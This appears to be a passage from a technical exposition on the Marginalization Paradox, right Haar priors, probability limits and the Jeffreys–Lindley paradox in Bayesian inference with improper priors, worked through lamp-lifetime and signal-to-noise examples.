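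Stone and colleagues blame B1. They object to letting the flat prior on φ, a convention B1 adopted for lack of anything better, override the distribution of *z*, which is part of the scientific description of the lamps. Their argument is persuasive for this example, because B2 reached an answer without assigning any weights to the timer's speed, and it is hard to see what B1's weights could have added except an error.

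### The 1/φ prior removes it

Give φ the prior 1/φ, which the earlier argument from units recommended for an unknown rate. B1's integral becomes

$$\pi(\theta)\,\theta\int_0^\infty\varphi\,e^{-\varphi(\theta x+y)}\,d\varphi=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,\theta}{(\theta x+y)^2}\;\propto\;\frac{\pi(\theta)\,\theta}{(\theta+z)^2},$$

which is B2's answer. This prior is also improper, so an infinite total is not enough to cause the conflict.

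With *z* = 2, the timer speeds φ that fit the recorded lifetimes under θ = 1 are twice as large as those that fit under θ = 4, and their range is twice as wide. The flat prior went wrong by giving the wider range twice the weight, which is the factor of 2 separating B1's odds from B2's. The 1/φ prior gives the two ranges equal weight because they have the same width on a logarithmic scale.

The flat prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of what to be ignorant about. The engineer could just as well have described the unknown speed by the rate of the first lamp, θφ, or by either lamp's average recorded lifetime. Giving each of these a flat prior, independent of θ, leads to different results from the same data:

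| Quantity with a flat prior | Posterior is π(θ) times | Probability of θ = 1 when *z* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the second lamp, φ | θ/(θ + *z*)³ | 2/3 |
| Rate of the first lamp, θφ | θ²/(θ + *z*)³ | 1/3 |
| Average lifetime of the second lamp, 1/φ | θ/(θ + *z*) | 1/3 |
| Average lifetime of the first lamp, 1/(θφ) | 1/(θ + *z*) | 2/3 |
| Logarithm of any of the four | θ/(θ + *z*)² | 1/2 |

For a fixed θ, the first lamp's rate is θ times the second's, so ignorance about one should amount to ignorance about the other. But switching from a flat prior on one rate to a flat prior on the other multiplies the weights by θ, which introduces an assumption about the quantity the engineer is trying to learn. Taking logarithms turns the multiple into a shift, which leaves a flat prior unchanged.

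The conflict also arises when θ can take any positive value. Suppose the engineer has no information about θ either and gives it the prior 1/θ. With the flat prior on φ, B1's posterior density is 2*z*²/(θ + *z*)³, which puts a probability of 3/4 on θ being less than *z*, for every *z*. But whatever θ and φ are, *z* exceeds θ exactly half the time. This is another form of the strong inconsistency described in the previous section. With the prior 1/φ, the posterior density is *z*/(θ + *z*)² and the probability is 1/2, which matches this frequency. Lindqvist and Taraldsen note that a non-Bayesian analysis also gives this last density, as the best confidence distribution for θ that respects the symmetry of the problem.

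### The general form and the right Haar prior

Dawid, Stone and Zidek's general version splits the data into two parts, *y* and *z*, and the parameters into η and ζ. Here ζ is the quantity of interest, η is the nuisance parameter and *y* is whatever must be added to *z* to recover the full data. In the lamp example ζ is θ, η is φ, *z* is the ratio of lifetimes, and the first lifetime *x* can play the part of *y*. The paradox needs three things to be true together:

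- The distribution of *z* depends only on ζ.
- B1, starting from an improper prior on η and ζ and using all the data, gets a posterior for ζ that depends only on *z*.
- No prior on ζ alone, combined with the distribution of *z*, gives that posterior.

In many such problems, the first two result from a symmetry. Speeding up the timer multiplies both lifetimes by the same number, divides φ by it, and leaves *z* and θ unchanged. These changes of speed form a *group*, a set of transformations in which any two can be combined and any one can be undone. An unknown unit of measurement, whether of time, length or utility, always gives rise to such a group.

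The *right Haar prior* is the prior that this symmetry fixes for the nuisance parameter. For an unknown scale it is proportional to 1/φ, and for an unknown zero point it is flat. The reason it works for scales is short. For given values of *z* and θ, the density of *x* has the form φ*g*(φ*x*), where *g* is the density that *x* would have if φ were 1. Weighting by 1/φ and integrating gives

$$\int_0^\infty\varphi\,g(\varphi x)\,\frac{d\varphi}{\varphi}=\int_0^\infty g(\varphi x)\,d\varphi=\frac1x,$$

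because *g* is a density and integrates to 1. The result contains no θ, so knowing *x* in addition to *z* changes nothing, and B1 must agree with B2. With a flat prior the same integral is the mean of *g* divided by *x*². For the lamps that mean is 2/(θ + *z*), which is where B1's extra factor came from.

Lindqvist and Taraldsen suspect that 1/φ succeeds by coincidence, since *z* still has infinite weight everywhere under this prior and their theory doesn't allow conditioning on it. But coincidence is an unlikely explanation for the agreement, because the calculation above uses only the facts that φ is a scale and that neither *z* nor θ depends on the unit. It uses nothing specific to lamps or exponential distributions. Their objection does bear on the separate question of whether B1 and B2 are justified in the answer they share.

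### A ratio of mean to spread

The other well-known example is harder to dismiss because B1 uses a prior that most textbooks recommend, whereas an engineer who had read Jaynes might call the flat prior on φ a beginner's mistake.

Take *n* readings from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the quantity of interest be θ = μ/σ, the mean measured in units of the spread. An engineer might call this a signal-to-noise ratio. The standard prior is *dμ dσ*/σ, flat in μ and proportional to 1/σ in σ, which is what both Jeffreys and Jaynes settled on. Now rewrite it in terms of θ and σ. Since μ = θσ, a small step *dμ* at fixed σ equals σ*dθ*, and so

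$$\frac{d\mu\,d\sigma}{\sigma}=d\theta\,d\sigma,\qquad\qquad \frac{d\mu\,d\sigma}{\sigma^2}=d\theta\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma}.$$

Once θ is the parameter of interest and σ is the nuisance parameter, the standard prior is flat in σ. It has the same defect as the flat prior on the timer's speed, although nobody chose a flat prior for a scale parameter.

The natural statistic is *r*, the sum of the readings divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Like θ, it does not change if the unit does. The formulas in *Remarks on Improper "Ignorance" Priors* give B1's posterior under the standard prior as

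$$e^{-n\theta^2/2}\int_0^\infty\omega^{\,n-2}\,e^{-\omega^2/2+r\theta\omega}\,d\omega,$$

up to a constant, so B1's answer depends on the data only through *r*. The distribution of *r* in turn depends only on θ, and as a function of θ its density is proportional to

$$e^{-n\theta^2/2}\int_0^\infty\omega^{\,n-1}\,e^{-\omega^2/2+r\theta\omega}\,d\omega.$$

The two integrals differ by one power of ω, and no prior for θ can compensate for it. If the readings sum to zero, *r* is 0 and neither integral contains θ, so B2 could match B1 only with a flat prior. For any other *r*, the ratio of the integrals varies with θ, so a flat prior fails. If B1 uses the prior *dμ dσ*/σ² instead, this restores the missing power of ω, and B1 agrees exactly with a B2 whose prior on θ is flat.

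With little data, the difference is large. For two readings, 1 and 3, the posterior density at θ = 2 is 0.89 times the density at θ = 0 under the standard prior, and 2.85 times under *dμ dσ*/σ².

The engineer with the lamps had a definite prior for θ and added the flat prior on φ as an afterthought. Here a single prior covers μ and σ together, and someone has to work out what it implies about θ alone. Stone and colleagues regard this as the worse situation, because different choices of the second variable suggest different priors for the first. The standard prior seems to give σ weight 1/σ when written as *dμ dσ*/σ, but constant weight when written as *dθ dσ*.

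### Which symmetry counts

The standard prior also has a symmetry justification. Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, points out that *dμ dσ*/σ is the right Haar prior for the full group of shifts and changes of unit. (The left Haar prior is different, *dμ dσ*/σ², because shifting and then stretching is not the same as stretching and then shifting.) A right Haar prior therefore protects against the paradox only if it belongs to the appropriate group. Shifts change θ = μ/σ because they change μ but not σ, whereas changes of unit leave θ the same. For changes of unit alone, the right Haar prior is 1/σ at a fixed value of θ, which is *dμ dσ*/σ² in the original variables.

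Dawid also explains why B1's answer under the standard prior depends on *r* alone without being a Bayesian answer to *r*. The sample mean is μ + σ*E*₁ and the sample standard deviation is σ*E*₂, where the errors *E*₁ and *E*₂ have known distributions. R. A. Fisher's *fiducial* method, an attempt to get probabilities for unknowns without a prior, carries those distributions over unchanged after the data are in and solves the equations for μ and σ. In this problem it reproduces the posterior from *dμ dσ*/σ. Dividing one equation by the other gives

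$$\frac{\bar x}{s}=\frac{\theta+E_1}{E_2},$$

which one can solve for θ knowing only the ratio on the left, and that ratio carries the same information as *r*. So B1's distribution for θ does follow from *r*, but by Fisher's route. Lindley had proved in 1958 that for a single unknown this route leads to a Bayesian posterior only when the problem is, perhaps after relabelling, one of finding a location under a flat prior. The problem of inferring μ/σ from *r* is not of that kind.

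The correlation between two normally distributed quantities, such as height and weight, behaves in the same way. Dawid describes a right Haar prior for this problem that changes when one swaps the order of the two quantities. Both versions give the same posterior for the correlation, which depends only on the sample correlation. But again, no prior for the correlation alone would produce that posterior.

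Always using *dμ dσ*/σ² would repair the inference about μ/σ but damage the inference about μ. After the readings 1 and 3, the standard prior gives a 95% interval for μ of 2 ± 12.7, the same as the ordinary confidence interval, which contains the true mean in 95% of repeated samples. The alternative prior gives 2 ± 3.0, and intervals calculated that way from two readings contain the true mean only about 80% of the time. A statistician who knows nothing about μ and σ therefore does well with one prior for questions about μ and another for questions about μ/σ, even though the ignorance is the same in both cases.

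## Explanations of the paradox and what each permits

An engineer who gives the timer speed φ a flat prior presumably means that some very wide proper prior would give much the same answer, since hardly anyone believes that all speeds up to infinity are equally likely. But no proper prior on φ, however wide, produces the conflict between B1 and B2. Putting an upper cut-off on φ and then raising it shows where the conflict comes from. The published explanations of the paradox differ mainly in how they interpret this calculation.

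### Raising the cut-off on the timer's speed

Let φ have a uniform prior from 0 to *L*. Lindqvist and Taraldsen work out B1's posterior for this case:

$$\pi(\theta\mid x,z)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi(\theta)\,\theta}{(\theta+z)^3}\left[2-e^{-A}(A^2+2A+2)\right],\qquad A=Lx(\theta+z).$$

For fixed lifetimes, *A* grows with *L* and the bracketed term tends to 2 for every θ, so B1's answer approaches the flat-prior one. In the running example, where θ is 1 or 4 with equal prior probability and *z* is 2, B1's probability of θ = 1 tends to 2/3.

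But *L* and *x* enter the formula only through their product. An engineer with this prior expects φ to be around *L*/2, and so expects recorded lifetimes of roughly 1/*L*. Doubling *L* halves the expected lifetimes and leaves the distribution of *Lx* unchanged. Typical data therefore get no closer to the limit as the prior widens.

| *Lx* | B1's probability of θ = 1 when *z* = 2 | Chance of a larger *Lx*, given *z* = 2 |
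|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

When *Lx* is small, both lifetimes are shorter than expected even at the highest permitted φ, and θ = 4 helps explain why the first is so short. When *Lx* is large, φ must be far below *L*, so the cut-off hardly matters and B1 gets the flat-prior answer.

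B1's probability, averaged over the values of *Lx* that can accompany *z* = 2, is exactly 1/2, which is B2's answer. It never exceeds 2/3 and falls short of it by 1/6 on average, whether *L* is 10 or 10 million. It comes within 0.01 of 2/3 less than a quarter of the time. If *L* is 1,000 and the first lamp lasts 1 unit on the timer, the posterior is indistinguishable from the limit, but the chance of a reading that long under the prior, given *z* = 2, is about 1 in 2,000.

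So 2/3 is the right answer for someone who had a wide uniform prior and then recorded surprisingly long lifetimes. The flat prior gives that answer for every *x*, as if every possible reading were surprisingly long.

Stone and colleagues make this argument with an exponential prior instead of the sharp cut-off, and conclude that B1's answer does not approximate these posteriors in any reasonable sense. They then approach the 1/φ prior using gamma distributions with both parameters equal to a small number λ. With these priors, typical data do give posteriors close to the limit. At λ = 0.01, the chance that *x* is at least 1 is about 95%, and for any such *x* with *z* = 2, B1's probability of θ = 1 is between 0.500 and 0.502.

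### Jaynes and the charge of different information

Jaynes, who had derived the 1/φ prior from symmetry, thought the paradox was a blunder by its discoverers. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter of his textbook, he traces a family of paradoxes to arithmetic done directly on infinite sets. For example, one can "prove" that a series sums to any number by cancelling infinitely many terms at once. He proposes doing the whole calculation with finite quantities and taking the limit last. An improper prior then has meaning only as the limit of a specified sequence of proper priors.

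Jaynes concludes that B1 is right and that B2 has solved a different problem. His own example is a string of waiting times whose rate changes by a known factor at an unknown point, but the argument also applies to the lamps. Give φ the prior φ^(−*k*), for any *k* below 3. B1's posterior is then proportional to π(θ)θ/(θ + *z*)^(3−*k*), and at *z* = 2 the odds on θ = 1 are 2^(1−*k*). The probability that θ = 1 is therefore 2/3 for *k* = 0, 1/2 for *k* = 1 and 1/3 for *k* = 2. Each posterior depends on the data only through *z*, but the function of *z* changes with *k*. The prior on φ therefore still matters after *x* has dropped out, and B2 ignores it. On this view, B1 and B2 reach different conclusions because they have different prior information, which is not a paradox.

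He also disputes the proof that proper priors prevent the conflict. The proof assumes that B1 has a proper prior and a posterior that depends on *z* alone. Jaynes shows that for an unknown scale only the priors φ^(−*k*) have that effect, and they are all improper. With a proper prior, B1 uses *x*, which B2 does not have, so their posteriors cannot be compared as the proof requires. He is right, as the table above illustrates, but the objection to B1 needs only a much weaker assumption, that the probability given *z* is the average of the probabilities given *z* and *x*. This holds for every proper prior.

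That objection is hard to avoid in one of Jaynes's own exercises, which asks the reader to show that someone with B1's prior who is not told *x* must agree with B2. With the cut-off in place, this person's probability that θ = 1 is 1/2 for every *L*, so the limit is 1/2. Once the person is told *x*, the probability tends to 2/3, whatever *x* is. Both calculations take the limit last, and together they describe someone who knows in advance that learning *x* will raise the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Earlier in the chapter, Jaynes insists that this cannot happen, because a weighted average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged.

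He could answer that the averaging over *x* must also come before the limit. For any finite *L* the average is indeed 1/2. But then the engineer can't use 2/3 in planning, for instance to decide whether reading the timer is worth the trouble. The answer in this example depends on what is held fixed while taking the limit, and the rule "take limits last" doesn't specify that.

Jaynes's account is more constructive about *k* = 1. B1 and B2 agree under that prior, so he reasons that it adds no information about θ, and he proposes defining complete ignorance as such agreement. This works well for the lamps. For the ratio μ/σ, however, B1 and B2 disagree under the standard prior *dμ dσ*/σ, which Jaynes regards as uninformative. He says that the mere existence of σ must be information that B2 lacks.

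The algebra behind that remark contains a mistake. In his draft, he finds the two integrals equal and attributes the disagreement to a leftover factor involving *n* − *r*². That factor does not contain μ/σ, so it would cancel when B2 normalises. The disagreement comes from the missing power of ω described in the previous section, and the prior *dμ dσ*/σ² removes the disagreement even though σ still exists. Jaynes's definition therefore gives *dμ dσ*/σ² as the ignorance prior for questions about μ/σ, but his symmetry argument gives *dμ dσ*/σ, and the two priors cannot both represent a single state of "complete ignorance" about μ and σ.

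Jaynes would let an engineer use any improper prior that is the limit of a stated sequence of proper priors, provided the posteriors converge to a proper distribution. The flat prior on φ qualifies, as a state of knowledge in which high values of φ are more likely than they would be under ignorance. Jaynes admits that he had used improper priors carelessly for years, which worked because the problems were simple and the data overwhelmed the prior. He thinks it would be quite wrong to pass to an improper prior in more complex problems, where prior information is essential.

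Dawid, Stone and Zidek replied to Jaynes in *Critique of ET Jaynes's "Paradoxes of probability theory"* (1996). As Wallstrom points out, they agree with Jaynes that infinity is useful only as an idealised approximation to something finite. They disagree with him about which approximation counts. Jaynes relies on pointwise limits, while Dawid, Stone and Zidek rely on probability limits.

They also defend B2 on a principle that doesn't involve limits. If a method of inference applied to *y* and *z* gives an answer that depends only on *z*, it should give the same answer when applied to *z* alone. Stone and colleagues later offered to bet against B1 on simulated pairs of θ and *z*, and generating these pairs doesn't require a timer.

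### Which infinity B1 cancels

The principle about *y* and *z* is the target of Wallstrom's *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors* (2003). He accepts the principle but denies that it applies to B1, because B1 never had the answer to a real problem of inference. Averaging the lamp data over a flat prior on φ gives *x* and *z*, for each θ, the density

$$\int_0^\infty \theta\varphi^2x\,e^{-\varphi x(\theta+z)}\,d\varphi=\frac{2\theta}{x^2(\theta+z)^3}.$$

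The density's integral over *x* is infinite because the density grows too fast as *x* approaches zero. Without φ, the model therefore does not give the data a probability distribution, and a posterior calculated from it has no guaranteed meaning. To derive a posterior given *z* alone from this density, B1 has to cancel an infinite integral of 1/*x*² from the numerator and denominator of a fraction. Wallstrom compares this to cancelling infinity in ordinary arithmetic, which unsurprisingly leads to contradictions.

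The lamps show how much room the cancellation leaves. Suppose one makes the integral finite by discarding all values of *x* below some tiny ε. The remaining weight on θ is

$$\pi(\theta)\,\frac{2\theta}{(\theta+z)^3}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

and ε cancels to leave B1's answer. Now discard instead the cases where *x*(θ + *z*) is below ε. The lower end of the integral moves to ε/(θ + *z*), the weight gains a factor of θ + *z*, and ε cancels to leave B2's answer. Both rules discard only extremely short lifetimes. A cut-off on φ works much like the second rule, since it suppresses cases where *x*(θ + *z*) is well below 1/*L*, and this is why a proper prior always sides with B2 about *z* alone.

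With the 1/φ prior, the infinite integral is that of 1/*x*. Between two bounds, this integral depends only on their ratio, so dividing both by θ + *z* does not change it. The cancellation is still formal, but harmless. Wallstrom's objection applies equally to this prior and the flat one, because the averaged density of the data is improper under both. The objection therefore explains why B1's argument has a gap, but not why the flat prior produces the paradox and the 1/φ prior doesn't.

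Wallstrom credits Jaynes with tracing the paradox to the careless handling of infinities, but thinks Jaynes did not entirely succeed in reconciling B1 and B2 through their prior information. If B1's argument fails, there is no reason to expect B1 and B2 to agree.

This defence removes one argument for banning all improper priors, but it does not justify using any particular one. Supporters of improper priors still have to find a meaning for the posterior and then show that each step of a calculation is consistent with it.

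### Probability theory with infinite totals

Perhaps B1 and B2 are both mistaken to think that the flat prior implies anything about *z* alone. Chang and Pollard's *Conditioning as disintegration* (1997), a paper on defining conditional probabilities rigorously, reaches this conclusion. Their test is whether a quantity is *σ-finite*, meaning that one can divide its possible values into countably many sets of finite weight. The flat prior on the real line is σ-finite because each unit interval has weight 1. Under the flat prior on φ, the pair (*x*, *z*) is also σ-finite, but *z* alone is not, because every interval of *z* has infinite weight.

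A two-outcome version of one of their examples shows why this matters. A coin lands heads with probability 0.9. A second quantity *w* has a constant weight per unit along the whole real line, which is 1/0.9 after heads and 1/0.1 after tails. The joint weight with any value of *w* is then 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1 per unit for heads and 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1 per unit for tails, so heads and tails are equally likely for every value of *w*. The starting probability of heads is still 0.9, but it can't be recovered from the joint weights, because heads and tails each have infinite total weight and the same joint weights are compatible with any starting probability.

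Chang and Pollard accept both formulas for the lamps, provided each keeps all its conditions. The probability that θ = 1 is 1/2 given *z* and the speed φ, whatever the value of φ, and 2/3 given *z* and the lifetime *x*, whatever the value of *x*. If the total weights were finite, each formula would determine the probability given *z* alone, so they could not both be true. Here every interval of *z* has infinite weight, so neither formula determines that probability, and θ has no unique distribution given *z*.

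Stone and colleagues reply that this does not affect B2, because B2 starts from *z* alone and derives nothing from B1's joint weighting. Their reply seems right. Chang and Pollard have shown that one cannot obtain B2's answer by conditioning within B1's model, which is a limitation of that model. An engineer whose logbook recorded only the ratio of the lifetimes could infer nothing under B1's model, though the ratio and some experience with lamps are enough for an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

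Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2007), in *Bayes Theorem for Improper Priors*, turn the same test into a general theory. They keep the usual axioms of probability but allow the total weight to be infinite, provided the measure is σ-finite. Their theory is close to Alfréd Rényi's, which takes conditional probability as the basic notion. The ratio of two finite weights expresses a relative degree of belief, even if neither weight is a probability. Bayes' theorem holds in this theory whenever the data are σ-finite, and it always yields a proper posterior, but data that fail this test have no posterior.

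This clarifies what B1's prior means. The engineer multiplied π(θ), which puts 1/2 on each of the two values, by a flat weight on φ. In the joint model θ = 1 and θ = 4 each have infinite weight, so neither has a prior probability. Lindqvist and Taraldsen explain that π(θ) describes the distribution of θ given any particular value of φ. B2, by contrast, directly gives each value of θ a probability of 1/2. Taraldsen and Lindqvist conclude, much as Jaynes did, that the two start from different information and have no reason to agree.

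But the engineer did have a prior for θ itself, from experience with similar lamps. The flat weight on the timer's speed was supposed to express ignorance about that speed, but under this theory it destroys the information about the lamps, so it's hard to see it as a description of ignorance. Taraldsen and Lindqvist also note that their infinite weights can't be directly interpreted as long-run frequencies, because one cannot draw a sequence of independent values from an improper distribution.

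In practice, the theory is mainly a check that the posterior exists. The flat prior on φ passes this check, as do 1/φ and the exponential prior *e*^θ that earlier shifted every estimate upwards. For the ratio μ/σ, someone with at least two readings may use the standard prior and condition on all the data, but may not then claim to have conditioned on *r*. The theory gives no reason to prefer one of these priors to another.

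In other cases the check seems too strict. Lindqvist and Taraldsen consider one measurement *y* of a sum θ₁ + θ₂, with a normal error of variance 1. If both unknowns have flat priors, *y* has infinite weight everywhere, so the theory gives no posterior even for the sum. Yet if θ₂ has a flat prior and θ₁ has any proper prior, the posterior for the sum is normal with mean *y* and variance 1. They refuse to extend this result to two flat priors, because the same kind of step misled B1. But here wide proper priors support the extension. If θ₁ and θ₂ have independent normal priors, the sum has a normal prior too, and as these priors widen, the posterior for the sum approaches the same answer, including for typical data.

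### Stone's condition for a probability limit

Wallstrom's 2007 paper offers a stricter remedy, which replaces formal posteriors with probability limits and uses typical data as the test. Wallstrom reports a theorem that if the posterior for all the unknowns is a probability limit, then integrating out the nuisance parameter gives a posterior for the quantity of interest that is also a probability limit. The paradox therefore cannot arise if all the posteriors used are probability limits.

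In the lamp example, this rules out the flat prior on φ. With the cut-off at *L* and *z* = 2, B1's actual probability differs on average from 2/3 by 1/6 and from B2's 1/2 by about 0.13. Neither difference shrinks as *L* grows. The 1/φ prior passes, as the gamma distributions showed.

According to Wallstrom, Stone proved that in problems with a symmetry group, such as changes of unit, a formal posterior can be a probability limit only if the prior is the right Haar prior and the group is *amenable*.

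Roughly, a group is amenable if, for any one transformation, there are regions so large that the transformation moves only a tiny fraction of the region outside it. For example, shifting the interval from −*n* to *n* on the real line by 5 units moves 5/(2*n*) of it outside, a fraction that becomes negligible as *n* grows. Changes of scale work the same way on a logarithmic axis. A prior cut off at the edges of such a region is almost indistinguishable from the uncut prior for most of the data it predicts, because few of those data come from near an edge.

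Some groups have no such regions. One example can be pictured as a network in which every point has four neighbours and no two routes ever meet again, so the only way back is to retrace one's steps. About two-thirds of the points within *n* steps of the start are exactly *n* steps away, however large *n* is. Most of any such region is edge, so a prior cut off there is always distorted for a large share of the data. Stone's Flatland puzzle, which the next section discusses, has this structure.

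The right Haar prior matters because the edge of the truncated range must carry little of the prior weight. Under a flat prior from 0 to *L*, half of the weight on φ lies within a factor of 2 of the upper cut-off, whatever *L* is. Under the prior 1/φ between 1/*L* and *L*, that share is about 5% when *L* is 1,000 and 2.5% when it is a million. The group in the timer problem is amenable whichever prior is used, but the share near the edge shrinks towards zero only under the 1/φ prior.

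Shifts and changes of scale together also form an amenable group, and its right Haar prior is the standard *dμ dσ*/σ. The posterior for μ and σ is then a probability limit, and by Wallstrom's theorem so is B1's posterior for μ/σ. But no prior on μ/σ, combined with the distribution of *r*, can produce that posterior. Wallstrom answers that a probability limit has to obey Bayes' rule only approximately, and only for data that are probable under the widening priors.

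To approximate the standard prior, a proper prior must have a range for μ much wider than nearly all the permitted values of σ. If σ lies between 0.001 and 1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and μ is uniform between minus and plus one million, the chance that μ/σ is between −10 and 10 is less than 1 in 1,000. Typical data therefore have a very large mean relative to their spread, which puts *r* almost at the end of its range. The probability limit supports B1's answer there, but for two readings such as 1 and 3, where the mean and the spread are of similar size, it gives B1 no support against B2. The paradox is resolved in the sense that the limits are mutually consistent, but a statistician with ordinary data about a signal-to-noise ratio still has to choose between *dμ dσ*/σ and *dμ dσ*/σ².

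Probability limits thus permit right Haar priors for location and scale problems, which cover the most common uses of improper priors. Wallstrom thinks this is why formal posteriors have such a good record in simple problems. These priors are permitted only under a restriction on the data, which is easy to forget because it doesn't appear in the formula for the posterior.

Wallstrom's remedy appears to fail for problems with several correlated measurements. A statistician who records height and weight could equally well record their sum and difference, or any other pair of linear combinations from which one can recover the originals. Someone who regards all these choices as equivalent wants a prior that respects the full group of invertible linear transformations. For two or more measurements, this group is not amenable because it contains a branching network like the one described above.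 Wallstrom writes that the probability limits for such ignorance priors appear not to exist. He cites Eaton and Sudderth, who showed that many standard posteriors in multivariate statistics are strongly inconsistent, which rules them out as probability limits. He concedes that his remedy works for only a very limited range of problems, and that the paradox remains a serious challenge to the idea of a unique prior for ignorance.

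Allowing fewer transformations can make the group amenable again. One way is to order the measurements and let each be mixed only with those before it. The resulting group has a right Haar prior. But someone has to choose the order, and in Dawid's example of the correlation between height and weight, swapping the two changes the prior.

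## Hypothesis tests and bets under an improper prior

Replacing the flat prior on φ with 1/φ settles the dispute about the lamps, but the new prior is still improper. Statisticians have two other objections to improper priors, neither of which involves a nuisance parameter. An improper prior can leave a hypothesis test without a definite result, and it can lead a statistician to offer bets that lose money on average whatever the truth is. Stone called the second problem strong inconsistency. According to Wallstrom, strong inconsistency and the Marginalization Paradox seem to have turned most statisticians against improper priors.

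### A constant that does not cancel

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the weight an AI system puts on privacy is exactly what its designers intended. Let δ be the true deviation from the target, in units of the measurement's standard error, so that the measured deviation *x* is normal with mean δ and variance 1. The evaluator observes *x* = 3 and compares the hypothesis that δ is 0 with the hypothesis that δ is some unknown nonzero number.

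Bayesians usually compare hypotheses with a *Bayes factor*, the density that one hypothesis gives to the data divided by the density that the other gives. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the posterior odds. An exact match gives a reading of 3 a density of 0.0044. The alternative gives it a density only after one averages over the possible values of δ, which takes a prior. With a flat prior of *c* per standard error, the Bayes factor in favour of a match is

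$$\frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-x^2/2}}{\int c\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-(x-\delta)^2/2}\,d\delta}=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-x^2/2}=\frac{0.0044}{c}\quad\text{at } x=3.$$

If *c* is 1, the reading favours a deviation by about 226 to 1. If *c* is 0.001, it favours a match by 4.4 to 1. The constant would cancel if the evaluator were only estimating δ, but it doesn't cancel here because it appears under only one hypothesis. Setting *c* to 1 by convention doesn't help, because the result would then depend on the choice of unit. A density of 1 per standard error is the same as a density of 0.001 per thousandth of a standard error.

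### Greater ignorance reverses the verdict

The evaluator could avoid the constant by giving δ a proper normal prior with mean 0 and a large standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor in favour of a match is then

$$\sqrt{1+\tau^2}\;\exp\left[-\frac{x^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}\right].$$

| τ | Bayes factor for a match when *x* = 3 | Probability of a match, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
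| 1 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.92 |

The test begins to favor an exact match once τ passes about 90, and beyond that the Bayes factor for a match grows roughly in proportion to τ. A vague prior can still seem harmless because, as in the earlier measurement example, the estimate of δ under the alternative barely changes once τ passes 10. An evaluator who chose τ = 1,000 to be safe has in effect assumed that any deviation has less than a 1% chance of being within 10 standard errors of zero. A reading of 3 is unlikely under an exact match, but even less likely under that assumption.

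Statisticians call this the *Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, or Bartlett's paradox when the prior widens as it does here. Lindley's 1957 version keeps the prior fixed and increases the sample size *n*, which shrinks the standard error and so makes the prior wider in units of the standard error. *On the Jeffreys–Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives a case in which the prior is as wide as the spread of a single observation, so τ is √*n*. With 16,818 observations and a result 1.96 standard errors from zero, a conventional significance test rejects the exact value at the 5% level, while a Bayesian who started from even odds gives it a probability of 95%. If the starting odds favour the exact value by ten to one, 164 observations are enough for the same 95%.

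Robert doesn't find the growing-sample version very troubling, because results don't stay 1.96 standard errors from zero as data accumulate. A real deviation's distance from zero, measured in standard errors, grows without limit, and the Bayes factor eventually reveals it. The widening prior is more serious, since the Bayes factor then goes to infinity for every fixed reading, but Robert still sees no paradox. A person who is completely undecided about δ under the alternative gives negligible weight to any region that fits the data, and cannot sensibly choose that alternative over a definite value. Robert also wants a realistic alternative because a Bayesian who rejects the exact value has to keep working with whatever replaces it.

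Druilhet suggests that the convergence of rescaled priors, described earlier, explains the paradox. The evaluator's full prior puts half its probability on δ = 0 and spreads the other half over a normal distribution. As that distribution widens to express greater vagueness, its probability on any bounded range shrinks to zero, so the rescaled full prior converges to a proper prior that puts all its probability on δ = 0.

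The blog post *The marginalization or Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* treats this problem and the Marginalization Paradox as one. A commenter objects that they are unrelated, and seems right about the mechanism. In the lamp example, B1's constant cancels and the prior 1/φ removes the conflict, whereas no improper prior for δ would determine *c*. Another commenter proposes replacing the exact value with a narrow normal distribution of standard deviation 0.001, mixed equally with a wide one of standard deviation 100. This is more realistic, since few quantities match a target exactly, but in the evaluator's units the Bayes factor at a reading of 3 is still 1.1. The result depends on the width of the alternative, whether or not the other hypothesis is a single point.

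### Robert's remedies

One of Robert's own proposals, from 1993, adjusts the prior odds to offset the widening. It sets the odds on an exact match equal to the alternative's prior density at δ = 0, which is 0.4/τ. The posterior odds on a match are then 0.0047 at τ = 10 and 0.0044 at τ = 1,000, which removes the reversal. Robert now considers the construction flawed, because one can change a density at a single point without changing any probability. The construction also makes the prior odds depend on the unit of δ. And an evaluator who claims to know less about the deviation must start out more confident that it exists, with prior odds on a match of 1 to 25 at τ = 10 and 1 to 2,500 at τ = 1,000.

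A more limited remedy, which Jeffreys had already considered, allows an improper prior only for unknowns that both hypotheses share. If the evaluator doesn't know how noisy the measurement is, the noise level can have the same 1/σ prior under both hypotheses, and the prior's constant cancels. The deviation itself still needs a proper prior. Robert sees no mathematical or statistical justification for insisting that the constant is the same under both hypotheses, but he thinks the remedy is useful.

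Other remedies change how one scores the hypotheses. The Bayes factor compares the logarithms of the two densities at the observed reading. Hyvärinen's score uses only the slope and curvature of each logarithm, which don't change when one multiplies the density by a constant. If *m* is the density a hypothesis gives to the reading, the score is

$$2\,\frac{d^2\log m}{dx^2}+\left(\frac{d\log m}{dx}\right)^2,$$

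and lower is better. An exact match scores *x*² − 2, which is 7 at a reading of 3. The flat prior makes *m* constant and so scores 0 whatever *c* is, while the normal priors with τ = 10 and τ = 1,000 score just below 0. All of them favour a deviation. The difficulty, as Robert says, is calibration. A difference of 7 is not a statement of odds, and simply choosing the lower score would reject a true match whenever the reading is more than 1.41 standard errors from zero, which happens 16% of the time.

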